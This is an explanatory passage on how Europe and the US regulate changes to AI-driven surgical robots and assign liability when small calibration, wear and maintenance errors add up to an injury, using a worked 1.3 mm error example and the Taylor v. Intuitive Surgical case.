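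The public argument in Europe is about how much outside review changes should receive, and neither side calls for banning changes entirely. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, wants clearer rules on which changes they can make themselves. Both have a commercial interest, since testing organisations earn money from reviews and manufacturers pay for them.

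The engineering case against locking is that a robot's behaviour can change as the machine wears, even if its model is fixed. The RAVEN-II's shoulder lost accuracy over six hours under load although its calibration network stayed the same, and checking the software version would not have revealed the change. Peng suggests recalibrating before each operation to address this problem. Writing about medical devices in general, the FDA counts learning from real-world data among the greatest potential benefits of AI.

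This strongly supports measuring and correcting the machine, but gives little reason to retrain the policy. A locked policy with a small, tested correction remains mostly traceable if the robot logs every correction. Retiring instruments earlier would also limit drift without changing the software, but each operation would cost more.

### When several causes add up

Suppose a surgical robot's tip is allowed an error of up to 1 mm, but it misses by 1.3 mm during a cut. An instrument near the end of its life contributed 0.5 mm, an arm overdue for maintenance 0.4 mm and an imperfect calibration 0.4 mm. No single error exceeded the limit, but removing any one of them would have kept the total within it. The instrument's maker, the hospital and the software developer can therefore each blame the other two causes.

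Liability law, rather than device approval, determines who pays for an injury. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. Poor maintenance by the hospital does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the patient, but the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

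A hospital that runs the manufacturer's calibration routine to correct two wrist angles is using the robot as intended. If the hospital retrains the policy on hospital data outside the manufacturer's control, it may become liable as a manufacturer, provided the modification is substantial.

In the US, responsibility depends largely on state law. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, not just the surgeon. For an ageing robot, such warnings could sensibly include maintenance intervals, instrument limits and the conditions under which calibration becomes unreliable.

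The calibration log would be important evidence in either system. If the team went ahead after a failed check, that would suggest the hospital was at fault. If the check passed because the camera could not detect the error, that would suggest a fault in the design. A surgeon at the console can hardly be expected to notice a 0.4 mm calibration error, but should not start an autonomous cut after a clear warning.
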